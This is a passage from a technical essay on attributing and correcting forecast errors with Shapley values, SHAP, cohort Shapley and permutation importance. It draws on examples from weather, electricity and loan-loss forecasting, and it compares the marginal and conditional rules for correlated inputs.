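Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok (2025), in *Forecast error diagnostics in neural weather models*, investigated which parts of the atmosphere cause forecast errors elsewhere. Their neural network forecasts the weather in 12-hour steps, feeding each forecast into the next step. After each step, they replaced the forecast in one region with data from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and measured how much the forecast improved elsewhere. Correcting the stratosphere or the lowest layer of the atmosphere substantially improved medium-range forecasts for the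 middle latitudes. Correcting the tropics made a negligible difference, even though the model's errors there were large relative to normal variability. So a region with large errors isn't necessarily the source of errors elsewhere, which a map of errors alone couldn't have shown.

Replacing inputs becomes ambiguous when several were wrong. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, give an example in which sales equal price times volume. The model predicted a price of $2 and a volume of 16, for sales of $32. The actual figures were $1 and 10, for sales of $10. An analyst who replaces the predictions with the actual values one at a time can split the $22 gap in two ways:

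| Order of replacement | Due to price | Due to volume |
|---|---|---|
| Price first | $16 | $6 |
| Volume first | $10 | $12 |
| Average of the two | $13 | $9 |

Price contributes more to the error in the first row, and volume contributes more in the second. The price was $1 too high and the volume was 6 units too high. The product of these two errors, $6, goes entirely to whichever input the analyst replaces first. The Shapley average in the last row splits the $6 equally.

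Banks forecast the loss on a loan by multiplying the amount owed, the probability of default and the fraction lost in a default. Mei and Lin, who work at JPMorgan Chase, use the Shapley average to split the gap between forecast and actual losses among these three factors. The fraction lost is observable only for loans that defaulted. For the rest, they use the model's own forecast as the "actual" value, so the split assigns no error to the model for that fraction. This kind of split can't detect errors in any part of a forecast whose actual value is unknown.

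The same calculation can explain the gap between two forecasts. In *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), Mei and Lin consider the annual stress tests in which the US Federal Reserve checks whether large banks could absorb severe losses, and the loss estimates that accounting rules require. The loans, economic scenario, models, business assumptions and managers' adjustments may all change from one run to the next. Analysts usually switch these from old to new one at a time, rerunning the system each time, but the amount attributed to each change then depends on the order, as it does with price and volume. The Shapley version removes that dependence.

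With k inputs, the exact calculation needs 2ᵏ − 2 extra runs, which is 30 for five inputs and 1,022 for ten. Sampling 50 random orders of ten inputs would approximate the values in at most 450 runs. The exact calculation drops to 190 runs if the ten inputs are grouped into five pairs and each pair's members are switched one after the other. But this changes how the interactions are divided, so Mei and Lin advise choosing the groups before seeing any results. Every mixture of old and new inputs also has to make sense. If a new model can't read last year's loan file, the model and the file have to change together and share one attribution. The paper compares the methods in theory and doesn't apply them to a real pair of runs.

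The approach would suit a load forecaster whose Tuesday forecast for Thursday is 600 MW higher than Monday's. Between the two forecasts, the temperature forecast changed, another day of load data arrived, and a colleague retrained the model. The approach treats the model version as another input to switch, so it can measure the effect of retraining, which a SHAP breakdown can't do because it explains one fixed model. With three inputs, this takes six extra runs. The result explains why the forecast changed, which helps to explain an error only if Monday's forecast was closer to the actual load.

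### One attribution, several possible causes

The main objection to all these methods is that an attribution locates a fault in an input without identifying the cause. Take a model that forecasts 1,000 MW plus 8 MW for every degree below the average temperature. On a day 20 degrees colder than average, it forecasts 1,160 MW, and the actual load is 1,040 MW. Temperature contributes +160 MW to the forecast, and its loss attribution is 40² − 120² = −12,800, so it made the forecast much worse. At least four different stories fit these numbers exactly:

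| Cause | What happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data | The thermometer read 15 degrees too low. It was really 5 degrees colder than average, which is worth 40 MW. | Compare the reading with a nearby weather station. |
| Drift | Many homes have switched from electric heating to gas, so each degree now adds only 2 MW. | See whether errors on cold days have grown over time. |
| Wrong functional form | Electric heaters run flat out once it is 5 degrees colder than average, so further cold adds nothing. The model assumes a straight line. | See whether equally cold days in the training data have the same error. |
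| Missing input | It was a public holiday, which lowered demand by 120 MW. | Look at other holidays, and at cold working days. |

The breakdown and the loss attribution depend only on the model, the recorded inputs and the actual load, so they are identical in all four cases, and no refinement of the Shapley calculation could tell the cases apart. The checks in the last column use other information, such as a second thermometer, older data or a calendar. Attributions shorten the search for the cause. In the hospital, they narrowed 2,185 features down to one and gave the date when its effect changed.

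The right fix also depends on the cause. Alam and colleagues' system responds to a change by retraining on recent data. That would have been right for the ablations, where durations really had fallen, but it would have been a mistake for the anaesthesia fault. The retrained model might have learned that a blank field often means general anaesthesia, and it would then have made errors again as soon as the hospital repaired the link.

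## Can explanations be used to correct forecasts?

A forecaster who can't find the cause of an error, or can't fix it, may still be able to predict the error. If a load model's forecasts are about 50 MW too low every Monday morning, adding 50 MW to them helps whatever the cause. A corrector is a second model that learns such adjustments from past errors. It resembles the error models in the previous section, except that its predictions are used to adjust the forecast. Researchers have used explanations as inputs to a corrector and to decide which forecasts to correct.

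### Feeding attributions to a second model

Heistrene, Belikov and colleagues (2025), in *An Improved and Explainable Electricity Price Forecasting Model via SHAP-Based Error Compensation*, trained a corrector on SHAP values to improve electricity price forecasts. An unofficial summary of the paper on the website FMRead describes the steps:

1. Train a base model to forecast day-ahead prices from inputs such as past prices, prices in neighbouring markets and system load. The researchers tried two kinds of neural network and XGBoost.
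2. Compute the SHAP values of each forecast.
3. Condense them into a few numbers, including φ_sum and φ_xtrm. Judging by the names, these are the sum of the SHAP values and the most extreme one.
4. Train the corrector to predict the base model's error from these numbers.
5. Add the predicted error to the forecast.

The researchers tested the method on the Italian market and on ERCOT's Houston zone. For Italy, they trained the base model on data from 2015 to 2017 and the corrector on data from 2018, then tested both on 2019 to 2021. In 2021, correction cut the mean absolute percentage error by 44% (from 5.73% to 3.23%) when the data resembled the training data, and by 18% (from 7.01% to 5.74%) when the data had shifted. The smaller gain after a shift is expected, because a corrector trained on 2018 can fix only the kinds of error the base model made that year.

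The method also flags a forecast as irregular if its distance from the training data exceeds three standard deviations. The corrector has only three inputs, so its SHAP breakdown is short enough for a trader to read. In the Italian fuel price surge of 2021 and the Texas price spikes of August 2019, φ_xtrm had much larger SHAP values for the flagged forecasts than for normal ones.

A flag like this is available before the price is known, so bidders can use it. But price spikes are easy to flag, since an unusually high price forecast is already a warning. The flag is worth adding only if it catches bad forecasts that a simple alarm on the forecast price or the inputs would miss.

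### Correctors that use no explanations

Using past errors to correct forecasts is an old idea, and it can work well without SHAP. In *Error Compensation Enhanced Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting*, Kontogiannis, Bargiotas and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network with 241 inputs on prices from Nord Pool, the Nordic power market. They then fitted an autoregression, a linear model that predicts the next error from the previous 24, and added the predicted error to the forecast. The table shows the mean absolute error after different numbers of passes through the training data.

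| Training passes | Uncorrected | Corrected | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.581 | 2.137 | 75% |
| 100 | 3.068 | 1.507 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 2.156 | 1.105 | 49% |

The correction helped most when the network had barely been trained. A corrector's percentage gain therefore depends heavily on how much the base model failed to learn. The gains of 44% in Italy and 49% in the Nordic market can't be used to rank the two methods.

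Halving the error of a well-trained network this way is also surprising. The corrected error is 39% below that of a carefully tuned benchmark network. Kontogiannis and colleagues describe a separate error series for each hour of the day, which would be legitimate, but they also mention predicting the error "of the next hour". If the corrector used errors from earlier hours of the day being forecast, it had information a day-ahead forecaster would not have.

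Other price forecasters report smaller gains. Ghimire and colleagues (2024) added an error-correction stage to a model of half-hourly prices in Queensland. The corrected model's accuracy index was 10% to 20% higher than that of benchmark models, depending on the season.

### Do SHAP values give the corrector anything new?

The gains in the Italian test are relative to the uncorrected forecaster. They show that correction helped, but not that SHAP did. There is a good reason to doubt that it could, at least in principle. In the definition by Lundberg and Lee, a SHAP value depends on the model, the input row x and an expectation over reference data. The model and the reference data are fixed once training ends, so the SHAP values are a function of x alone. If e is the forecast error, then

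$$E[e \mid x, \phi(x)] = E[e \mid x]$$

Adding SHAP values to the inputs doesn't improve the best possible prediction of the forecast's error. Estimating the SHAP values by sampling adds random noise, which doesn't help either. Loss attributions also contain information about the actual outcome, but nobody knows the outcome when the forecast needs correcting.

A forecast's SHAP values add up to the forecast minus the base value, so if φ_sum is their sum, the corrector receives the forecast shifted by a constant. It can learn from this that very high forecasts tend to be too high, but a regression of actual prices on forecast prices would also learn that.

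But real correctors have limited data, so the form of their inputs can matter. Suppose the base value is €50 and two forecasts are both €90. In the first, four inputs each add €10, and in the second, one input adds the whole €40. Suppose also that the base model overreacts when a single input dominates, so that prices in those hours average only €80. The forecast alone doesn't separate the two cases, but the largest contribution, φ_xtrm, is €10 in the first and €40 in the second, so a tree could separate them with one split. A corrector given 20 raw inputs instead would have to learn a separate threshold for each one from a year of data (8,760 hours).

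So any gain from SHAP has to come from presenting the same information in a form that is easier to learn. An experiment could test this by comparing several models on the same later years:

| Model | What an improvement over the previous row would show |
|---|---|
| Base model trained on 2015 to 2017 | |
| Base model retrained on 2015 to 2018, no corrector | The value of an extra year of data |
| Original base model, with a corrector given only the forecast | A steady tendency to forecast too high or too low |
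| The same, with the corrector also given the original inputs and past errors | Patterns the base model missed |
| The same, with the corrector also given SHAP values | A benefit from presenting the inputs as attributions |

The second row matters because the Italian corrector was trained on 2018 data and the base model wasn't, so part of the reported gain may come from the more recent data. The correctors should all use the same learning algorithm and get the same amount of tuning. A corrector with three inputs may also beat one with dozens just because it overfits less, so the experiment needs one more control that reduces the original inputs to three numbers without SHAP, for example by principal component analysis.

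If SHAP values help only by reducing what the corrector has to learn, their advantage should shrink as its training data grow. An advantage that stayed the same size with ten years of data would suggest that the controls were too weak.

### Correcting weather forecasts weeks ahead

The other use of explanations does not change the corrector. In *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting*, Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues (2022) corrected temperature and precipitation forecasts for the contiguous United States, two to six weeks ahead. The forecasts came from dynamical models, which simulate the physics of the atmosphere. Small errors in the simulation build up over weeks, and some build up the same way each time, so they can be found from past forecasts.

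Adaptive bias correction averages the outputs of three simple models:

- Dynamical++ averages forecasts issued on several days, subtracts the dynamical model's usual forecast for that place and time of year, and adds the usual observed value. It chooses how many days to use from their performance over the previous three years.
- Climatology++ ignores the dynamical model and forecasts a typical value for the time of year.
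- Persistence++ is a linear regression for each location that combines recent observations, the long-term average and the dynamical forecast.

The researchers scored forecasts for 2018 to 2021 at 376 grid points, using only data available on the day of each forecast. Their skill measure is

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\langle \hat{y} - c,\; y - c\rangle}{\|\hat{y} - c\|\,\|y - c\|}$$

Here ŷ is the map of forecast values, y is the map of observations and c is the long-term average for the date. The score is 1 when the forecast's departures from average have the right pattern, even if they are all half the right size. A forecast that is too cold everywhere scores lower, so removing a bias can raise the score.

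The correction raised the temperature skill of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) model by 60 to 90% over baselines of 0.18 to 0.25, and its precipitation skill by 40 to 69% over baselines of 0.11 to 0.15. (The paper's discussion swaps the two sets of figures.) The percentages are large partly because the baselines are low, and corrected temperature skill was still somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5. The correction also helped all seven other dynamical models the researchers tried, and none of these gains involved an explanation.

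### Cohort Shapley

After making the correction, Mouatadid and colleagues used explanations to find out when it was worth applying. For each forecast date, they calculated the skill gain, which is the skill of the corrected ECMWF forecast minus that of the "debiased" one, ECMWF's forecast after the centre's own standard adjustment. They then attributed the skill gain to climate conditions such as the pressure pattern over the Northern Hemisphere, the extent of sea ice, and the phase of the Madden-Julian Oscillation, a band of storms that travels east around the tropics.

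Ordinary SHAP doesn't suit this task. It would need a model that could output the skill gain for any mixture of conditions, including mixtures such as July with January's sea ice. Cohort Shapley, which Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019) introduced in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, needs only a record of observed cases. Its removal rule uses the average over similar cases:

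$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|C(S)|}\sum_{i \in C(S)} g_i$$

C(S) is the cohort of all past dates that resemble the date being explained on every condition in S, and gᵢ is the skill gain on date i. When S is empty, the cohort is the whole record. Each added condition narrows the cohort, and the Shapley formula averages the resulting changes over all orders in which the conditions can be added.

Suppose the average gain is 0.06 over all dates, 0.10 on dates in the same storm phase as the target date, 0.12 on dates with the same pressure pattern, and 0.20 on dates that match on both.

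| Order | Storm phase adds | Pressure pattern adds |
|---|---|---|
| Storm phase first | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Pressure pattern first | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The breakdown is 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.20.

The method in *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) can attribute both forecasts and forecast errors to variables that the model never used. The paper applies it to COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Race was not an input to COMPAS, and the researchers had its predictions but not the model itself. The average error attributed to race was +0.054 for White defendants, who reoffended more than predicted, and −0.036 for Black defendants, who reoffended less than predicted. A load forecaster could use the same calculation to check whether errors vary with a holiday flag that the model lacks.

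To define similar cases for a continuous variable, the analyst has to choose bins. Finer bins make the cases more alike but leave fewer in each bin. Mouatadid and colleagues divided each continuous variable into ten equal groups, and their percentages correspond to 418 forecasts. About 42 forecasts share a group on one variable, and about four share groups on two unrelated variables. With three unrelated variables, a forecast often has no others to be compared with. The method then divides up the skill gain from a single date, including any part of it that was luck.

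### Choosing when to correct

To turn the attributions into a rule, the researchers calculated how often each variable's attribution was positive in each of its bins. They labelled a bin "high-impact" if this share was within the 95% confidence interval of the variable's best bin. For precipitation three to four weeks ahead, the pressure pattern was most favourable in the positive phase of the Arctic Oscillation, when pressure over the Arctic is low. The storm band was most favourable in phases 2, 4, 5 and 8 of its cycle. All the values used are known on the day ECMWF issues the forecast, so a forecaster can look them up in time.

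The researchers then used the corrected forecast only when enough variables were in high-impact bins, and the debiased forecast otherwise. Skill in this table is multiplied by 100. The last column is calculated from the others as the debiased skill over all dates (15.28) plus the product of the share of dates corrected and the skill gain on those dates.

| High-impact variables required | Share of forecasts corrected | Corrected skill on those dates | Debiased skill on those dates | Overall skill of the rule |
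|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20.94 | 15.28 | 20.9 |
| 1 | 96% | 20.99 | 14.84 | 21.2 |
| 2 | 81% | 22.29 | 13.12 | 22.7 |
| 3 | 59% | 23.56 | 12.00 | 22.1 |
| 4 | 32% | 24.72 | 8.18 | 20.5 |
| 7 | 2% | 45.00 | 17.53 | 15.9 |

Correcting every forecast raised skill from 15.3 to 20.9, and requiring two high-impact variables before correcting a forecast raised it further to 22.7. Much of the further gain came from not correcting forecasts that were already good. On the 19% of dates left uncorrected under this rule, the debiased forecast had a skill of about 24, compared with about 15 for the corrected one.

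The 1.7 points are probably an overestimate. The researchers labelled the bins, chose the threshold of two and scored the rule on the same forecasts from 2018 to 2021, so some bins will have qualified by luck. The 418 forecasts also overlap, because ECMWF issued them twice a week and each covers two weeks. Four years contain only about 104 separate two-week periods, and even these are not fully independent, because conditions such as El Niño change slowly. Choosing the rule on the first three years and scoring it on the fourth would give a fairer estimate, though a noisy one.

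That test should also include a rule that uses no explanation, such as choosing the bins with the largest average skill gain. *Wholesale Electricity Price Forecasting using Integrated Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Network Model* (2021) describes another such rule, in which a price model for ERCOT adds its last error to the next forecast only if the price is very high and that error exceeds a threshold. If the model forecast $500, the price was $900 and the next forecast is $600, the corrected forecast is $1,000.

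The selection method needs no retraining and no new forecasts, and it can compare any two models. A utility with two load models could use weather and calendar variables to explain the daily difference in their errors, then switch between the models accordingly.

Several of the same researchers have since developed a version that corrects probabilities instead of single values. Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, apply it to every forecast. Their entry in ECMWF's real-time forecasting competition came first for all variables and lead times in autumn 2025, ahead of 34 other teams. The correction also improved PoET, a system that already adjusts ECMWF's forecasts with a neural network. It raised PoET's precipitation skill by 68 to 98%, from baselines of 0.03 to 0.04. For precipitation, the component that blends in recent observations,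 which PoET's correction doesn't use, contributed more.

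## Why are explanations ambiguous when inputs are correlated?

Every Shapley value depends on a removal rule. A model needs a value in every column, so the rule sets the values of the features treated as unknown. SHAP software applies a rule by default, so a forecaster may never notice that there was a choice.

Sarpong and Commey point out that the two usual rules agree only when the inputs are independent. But load 23 hours ago is close to load 24 hours ago, temperatures at neighbouring weather stations rise and fall together, and the month is a rough guide to the temperature.

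### Two ways to fill in a missing input

Suppose a model forecasts afternoon load from the temperatures at two weather stations, one in the city centre and one at the airport, and both read 36°C today. To calculate v(S), the expected forecast, from the city reading alone, the analyst needs substitute values for the airport reading.

The marginal rule draws substitutes from the reference data without regard to the city reading. It pairs the city's 36°C with an airport reading of 4°C from a January row, 19°C from an April row and so on, runs the model on each pair, and averages the forecasts. The conditional rule draws only airport readings that are plausible when the city is at 36°C, perhaps 33°C to 38°C. In symbols,

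$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Here x_S stands for the known values in the row, and X_S̄ stands for the unknown features, which vary at random. The two formulas differ only in the vertical bar, which means "given that".

A simpler option is to replace each unknown feature with one fixed value, such as zero. This is risky because the explanation can then depend on how the feature is coded. In an example from *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022), a man's sex contributes 0 to a prediction under one coding and −10 if the codes 0 and 1 are swapped, although the model is equivalent. A holiday flag would have the same problem if recoded as a working-day flag.

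The marginal rule is easy to compute because it needs only a set of reference rows. The conditional rule requires the distribution of the unknown features given every possible subset of known ones. Averaging over past rows that match on the known features works for one or two features, but hardly any past hours match the forecast hour on temperature, weekday and five lags at once. Analysts therefore have to approximate the distribution, for example by assuming the features are jointly normal, and it is hard to check how good the approximation is.

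Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule in 2017. To make the calculation practical, they assumed that the features were independent, which reduces the conditional rule to the marginal rule. The general-purpose KernelSHAP and the version of TreeSHAP that uses background data both use the marginal rule. Path-dependent TreeSHAP approximates the conditional rule, but it captures only part of the dependence between features. Two forecasters can therefore run SHAP on the same model and get different breakdowns.

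### The same forecast, split two ways

A linear model with two inputs is small enough to work out by hand. Let x₁ be the city temperature and x₂ the airport temperature, both standardised, which means rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Assume they are jointly normal with correlation r. The model forecasts how far load will be above average, in megawatts:

$$f = b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2$$

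Under the marginal rule, an unknown temperature averages 0 whatever the other one is. Under the conditional rule, the expected value of x₂ given x₁ is r·x₁, and the expected value of x₁ given x₂ is r·x₂. This gives the following expected forecasts:

| Features known | Marginal rule | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | b₁x₁ | b₁x₁ + r·b₂x₁ |
| x₂ only | b₂x₂ | b₂x₂ + r·b₁x₂ |
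| Both | b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ | b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ |

Under the marginal rule, revealing x₁ adds b₁x₁ whether it comes first or second, so its attribution is b₁x₁. Under the conditional rule, x₁ adds b₁x₁ + r·b₂x₁ if it comes first. If it comes second, it adds only b₁x₁ − r·b₁x₂, because x₂ has already revealed part of it. The average is

$$\phi_1 = b_1 x_1 + \frac{r}{2}\,(b_2 x_1 - b_1 x_2)$$

The extra term in the attribution of x₁ adds half of what x₁ predicts about x₂'s contribution and subtracts half of what x₂ predicts about x₁'s contribution. The attribution of x₂ is the same with the subscripts swapped, so the extra terms cancel when the two attributions are added.

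If a model uses only the city temperature, f = 10x₁, its forecast is 20 MW above average on a day when both temperatures are two standard deviations above average. The marginal rule assigns 20 MW to the city temperature and none to the airport temperature. With r = 0.9, the conditional rule assigns 20 + 0.45 × (0 − 20) = 11 MW to the city temperature and the other 9 MW to the airport temperature.

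A second model, f = 5x₁ + 5x₂, gives the same forecast that day and similar forecasts on other days. The two models' forecasts typically differ by 2.2 MW, while each model's forecasts vary by about 10 MW. If the correlation were 0.99, the typical difference would be only 0.7 MW.

| Model | Rule | City (MW) | Airport (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x₁ | Marginal | 20 | 0 |
| 10x₁ | Conditional | 11 | 9 |
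| 5x₁ + 5x₂ | Marginal | 10 | 10 |
| 5x₁ + 5x₂ | Conditional | 10 | 10 |

Every row adds up to 20 MW and satisfies the Shapley conditions for its own v(S). The marginal split depends on the model's formula, so it changes completely when the formula does. The conditional split depends mostly on the relationship between the two temperatures, so it is nearly the same whichever of them the model uses.

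### Credit for an input the model never uses

The most common objection to the conditional rule is that it gives credit to inputs the model doesn't use, as it does with the airport's 9 MW. If the airport thermometer failed and reported −40°C, the forecast from f = 10x₁ would not change. A forecaster who saw 9 MW in the waterfall plot and looked for a fault in that sensor would be wasting time.

When inputs are correlated, an explanation can give credit even to a feature that was never in the model. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model of five-year mortality on data from about 25,500 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. They left body mass index out of the model but included it among the features to be explained. The conditional rule gave it substantial credit because it is correlated with inputs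 the model uses, while the marginal rule gave it zero.

That credit is sometimes useful. For example, if a lender has removed a protected characteristic from a model, the conditional rule can show that the remaining inputs still act as a proxy for it.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP doesn't give this kind of credit, even though it approximates the conditional rule. If no tree splits on the airport temperature, revealing its value changes nothing, so its attribution is zero.

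### Forecasts for days that can't happen

The marginal rule has the opposite weakness, because it can pair temperatures that almost never occur together. With x₁ = 2 and r = 0.9, the expected airport temperature is about 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The marginal rule draws values centred on 0, so half of its substitutes are below 0, more than four standard deviations under the expected temperature. The airport would be that cold on only about one in 55,000 real days with the city at 2.

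Engineered features make this worse because the substituted values can make a row mathematically impossible. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a feature equal to the product of two others. If the rule fixes those two and draws the product separately, the model may have to forecast from a row where the two features are 2 and 3 but their product is listed as 11. The Texas load models had features of this kind, such as degree days multiplied by the hour. Rolling averages and maxima have the same problem, since a random draw can produce a three-day maximum that is lower than one of the three days.

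The impossible rows don't cause problems for a linear model with no such features, because it applies the same formula to them as to real days. A more flexible model was not trained on rows like these, so its output there can be anything.

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from a dataset of Boston house prices. A linear regression with a term for every pair of features predicted well on held-out houses, with an R² of about 0.92. For one house worth $8,800, the model predicted $6,000, yet the property-tax feature had a SHAP value of $448,000, almost all of which other features had to cancel. The model predicted a price of about −$1 million for one of the rows used to compute that value. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected, probably because a tree can only predict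 averages of prices in its training data.

Boosted trees usually extrapolate to believable values, so a distorted breakdown of a forecast may not look strange enough for forecasters to question it.

### Rankings that depend on the training run

When two inputs are nearly identical, the data do little to determine how a model should split their combined effect between them. Suppose two temperature inputs have a correlation of 0.99 and true effects of 5 MW each, and a linear regression is fitted to 1,000 rows with independent noise of 20 MW. The regression estimates the sum of the two coefficients to within about 0.6 MW (one standard error), but their difference only to within about 9 MW. Coefficients of 10 and 0, or 0 and 10, would therefore be unsurprising, and the forecasts would be about as accurate as with 5 and 5.

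The same ambiguity arises in a boosted-tree model, which at each split picks whichever near-copy happens to reduce the training error slightly more. Some training methods resolve the ambiguity consistently. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, tends to share the effect between near-copies, while Lasso, which pushes coefficients to exactly zero, tends to pick one.

This can change a global ranking enough to affect which features an analyst keeps. Go back to a correlation of 0.9 and add a third input to both of the earlier models, wind speed, which is independent of temperature and has a coefficient of 8 MW. These are the mean absolute SHAP values in megawatts:

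| Feature | Marginal, 10x₁ | Marginal, 5x₁ + 5x₂ | Conditional, 10x₁ | Conditional, 5x₁ + 5x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City temperature | 8.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Airport temperature | 0 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Wind speed | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

An analyst who used the marginal values and dropped every feature below 5 MW would drop the airport from one model and both thermometers from the other, even though temperature is the strongest driver of load in each. The conditional values vary less between the two models, but they never rank temperature first because they always split its contribution between the two thermometers. Scoring the thermometers together, one of the remedies for correlated inputs, would avoid this.

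### Permutation importance forces the model to extrapolate

Permutation importance doesn't use Shapley values, but shuffling a column breaks its link with the others just as the marginal rule does. For a linear regression, the expected rise in mean squared error from shuffling feature j is twice the squared coefficient times the feature's variance. The city temperature scores 200 in the model f = 10x₁. In f = 5x₁ + 5x₂, each temperature scores 50, because halving a coefficient quarters the score. Shuffling both together would score 190, so near-copies can each look unimportant even when the model relies on them together.

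In flexible models, correlation can also raise the scores. Hooker and Mentch (2019) argued in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that this happens because permuting correlated features forces a model to extrapolate. Zhou joined them for a revised version in 2021, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*. They simulated an outcome from ten features with known coefficients. Five, including x₁ and x₂, had a coefficient of 1, so they should have tied. When all ten were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for random forests, neural networks and linear regressions. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance for the random forests and neural networks put those two above the other three, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The linear regressions still gave the right order.

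A smaller simulation shows what happens inside a random forest. The outcome depends only on x₁, but x₂ is closely correlated with x₁, so the training rows lie along a diagonal band from low values of both to high values of both. Shuffling x₂ moves many rows into the empty corners, where one feature is low and the other is high. A tree has no training data there, so it returns the average of a leaf that extends from one end of the band, the low end in some trees and the high end in others. The forest's forecast in the corners therefore depends partly on x₂, and shuffling makes x₂ look important even though it doesn't affect the outcome.

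Neural networks fail differently, by making erratic predictions in the corners. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 small networks on data like this and found that they disagreed with one another much more there than along the band. These erratic predictions raise the error after a shuffle, which also inflates the score.

More data helped when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, a larger sample reduced the inflation but did not eliminate it, even with 5,000 rows. A year of hourly data has 8,760 rows, and many of its lags have correlations well above 0.9, so a sample of that size may not solve the problem.

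Hooker and Mentch also tried an example close to forecasting, a random forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high in the usual permutation importance, but low when they shuffled it and retrained the forest before measuring the error. The dataset also contains a "feels-like" temperature, which probably explains why the retrained forest's error rose so little. An analyst choosing features from the first ranking might have kept temperature and dropped the year, even though the year was more useful.

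Whether a permutation score is too high depends on what it is supposed to measure. Borgonovo and colleagues reran the ten-feature simulation, defining a feature's correct importance as only the information it adds beyond all the others. By that standard, the importance of x₁ should fall from 0.167 to 0.033 as its correlation with x₂ rises from 0 to 0.9. Ordinary permutation left it near 0.167 even for the linear model, which is five times too high at a correlation of 0.9. Hooker and Mentch had counted the same score as correct because it reflected the true coefficient.

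### The case for each rule

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal rule is right in principle, not just a convenient approximation. They separate real-world features, such as the air temperature at the airport, from the numbers that go into the program. The two temperatures share causes in the world, but someone can change one of the program's inputs without changing the other. Since an explanation of the model is about the program, it should show what happens to the output when an input is set to its actual value while the others keep their usual distribution, which is what the marginal rule does. Using the rule requires knowing only that the inputs determine the output, not what causes what in the world.

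Their simplest counterexample to the conditional rule is the model f = x₁ with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the conditional rule credits x₂ with 0.25, half of the prediction's difference from the average, although the model doesn't use x₂. They conclude that estimating the conditional distribution to "improve" SHAP makes it worse.

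Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argue that v(S), the value assigned to a set of features S, should be the best guess of the forecast for someone who knows only those features. Under squared error, this is the conditional expectation. Someone who knows that the city is at 36°C, for example, would not expect a January temperature at the airport. The paper also says that independence, which the usual software assumes, is very rare in real data, and that explanations based on it can be badly wrong when features are strongly correlated.

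Each group ran experiments in which the other's rule gave large errors. Aas and colleagues simulated a linear model with three jointly normal features. The standard method was accurate when the features were independent, but all of the group's alternatives were more accurate once the correlation passed 0.05. Janzing and colleagues also used linear models with jointly normal features, and found that the marginal attributions were close to the truth while the conditional ones were often far off.

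The results are compatible because the two groups used different definitions of the correct explanation. Aas and colleagues measured errors against the exact conditional Shapley values. Janzing and colleagues used the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is what the marginal rule gives for a linear model. Each experiment shows how well software computes one of these quantities, but neither can show which one a forecaster should want.

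Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the marginal and conditional rules depends on the purpose, because the marginal rule is "true to the model" and the conditional rule is "true to the data". They tested the claim about the marginal rule on loan applications, using a logistic regression that predicted default. For each applicant, they changed the highest-ranked features to their average values, one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further when features were ranked by the marginal rule than by the conditional rule. This was bound to happen, because moving a feature to its average in a logistic regression changes the log odds of default by exactly its marginal attribution. The experiment therefore illustrates well what the marginal rule measures, but it isn't independent evidence for the claim.

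In a more informative test, they took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A Lasso model fitted to this data kept some genes and dropped others that were closely correlated with them. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes than the marginal ranking because it shared credit with the genes that the Lasso had dropped.

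But the marginal rule did about as well when they switched to an elastic net, which combines the Lasso and ridge penalties. An elastic net spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, so its marginal attributions are spread out too. Fitting it took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. This suggests that part of the problem attributed to SHAP comes from the model, and that a forecaster who wants a stable ranking may do better to change how the model is trained.

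The marginal rule is usually better for explaining forecast errors. If a weather feed delivered bad values last night, the forecaster wants to know how much those values moved the forecast, but the conditional rule would spread their effect over every feature that normally moves with the feed. For choosing which measurements to buy or which lags to build, the conditional rule comes closer, because it reflects the information a feature carries, including information the current model takes from other features. It still doesn't show whether the feature adds anything to the existing ones. For example, it credited a redundant thermometer with 9 MW.

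### Doubts about both rules

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22". The marginal rule depends on how the model behaves on rows that never occur, which has nothing to do with what it learned. Someone can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on real rows but behaved differently on the artificial rows KernelSHAP creates, so the explanations looked fair.

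The conditional rule avoids those rows, but it requires a second model of how all the features relate to one another, and errors in that model end up in the explanation. It also depends on which columns the analyst counts as features. Take the first section's load example, in which temperature and yesterday's load raised the forecast from 1,000 to 1,180 MW. Then add an exact copy of the temperature column:

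| Feature | Without the copy (MW) | With the copy (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's load | 100 | 106.7 |
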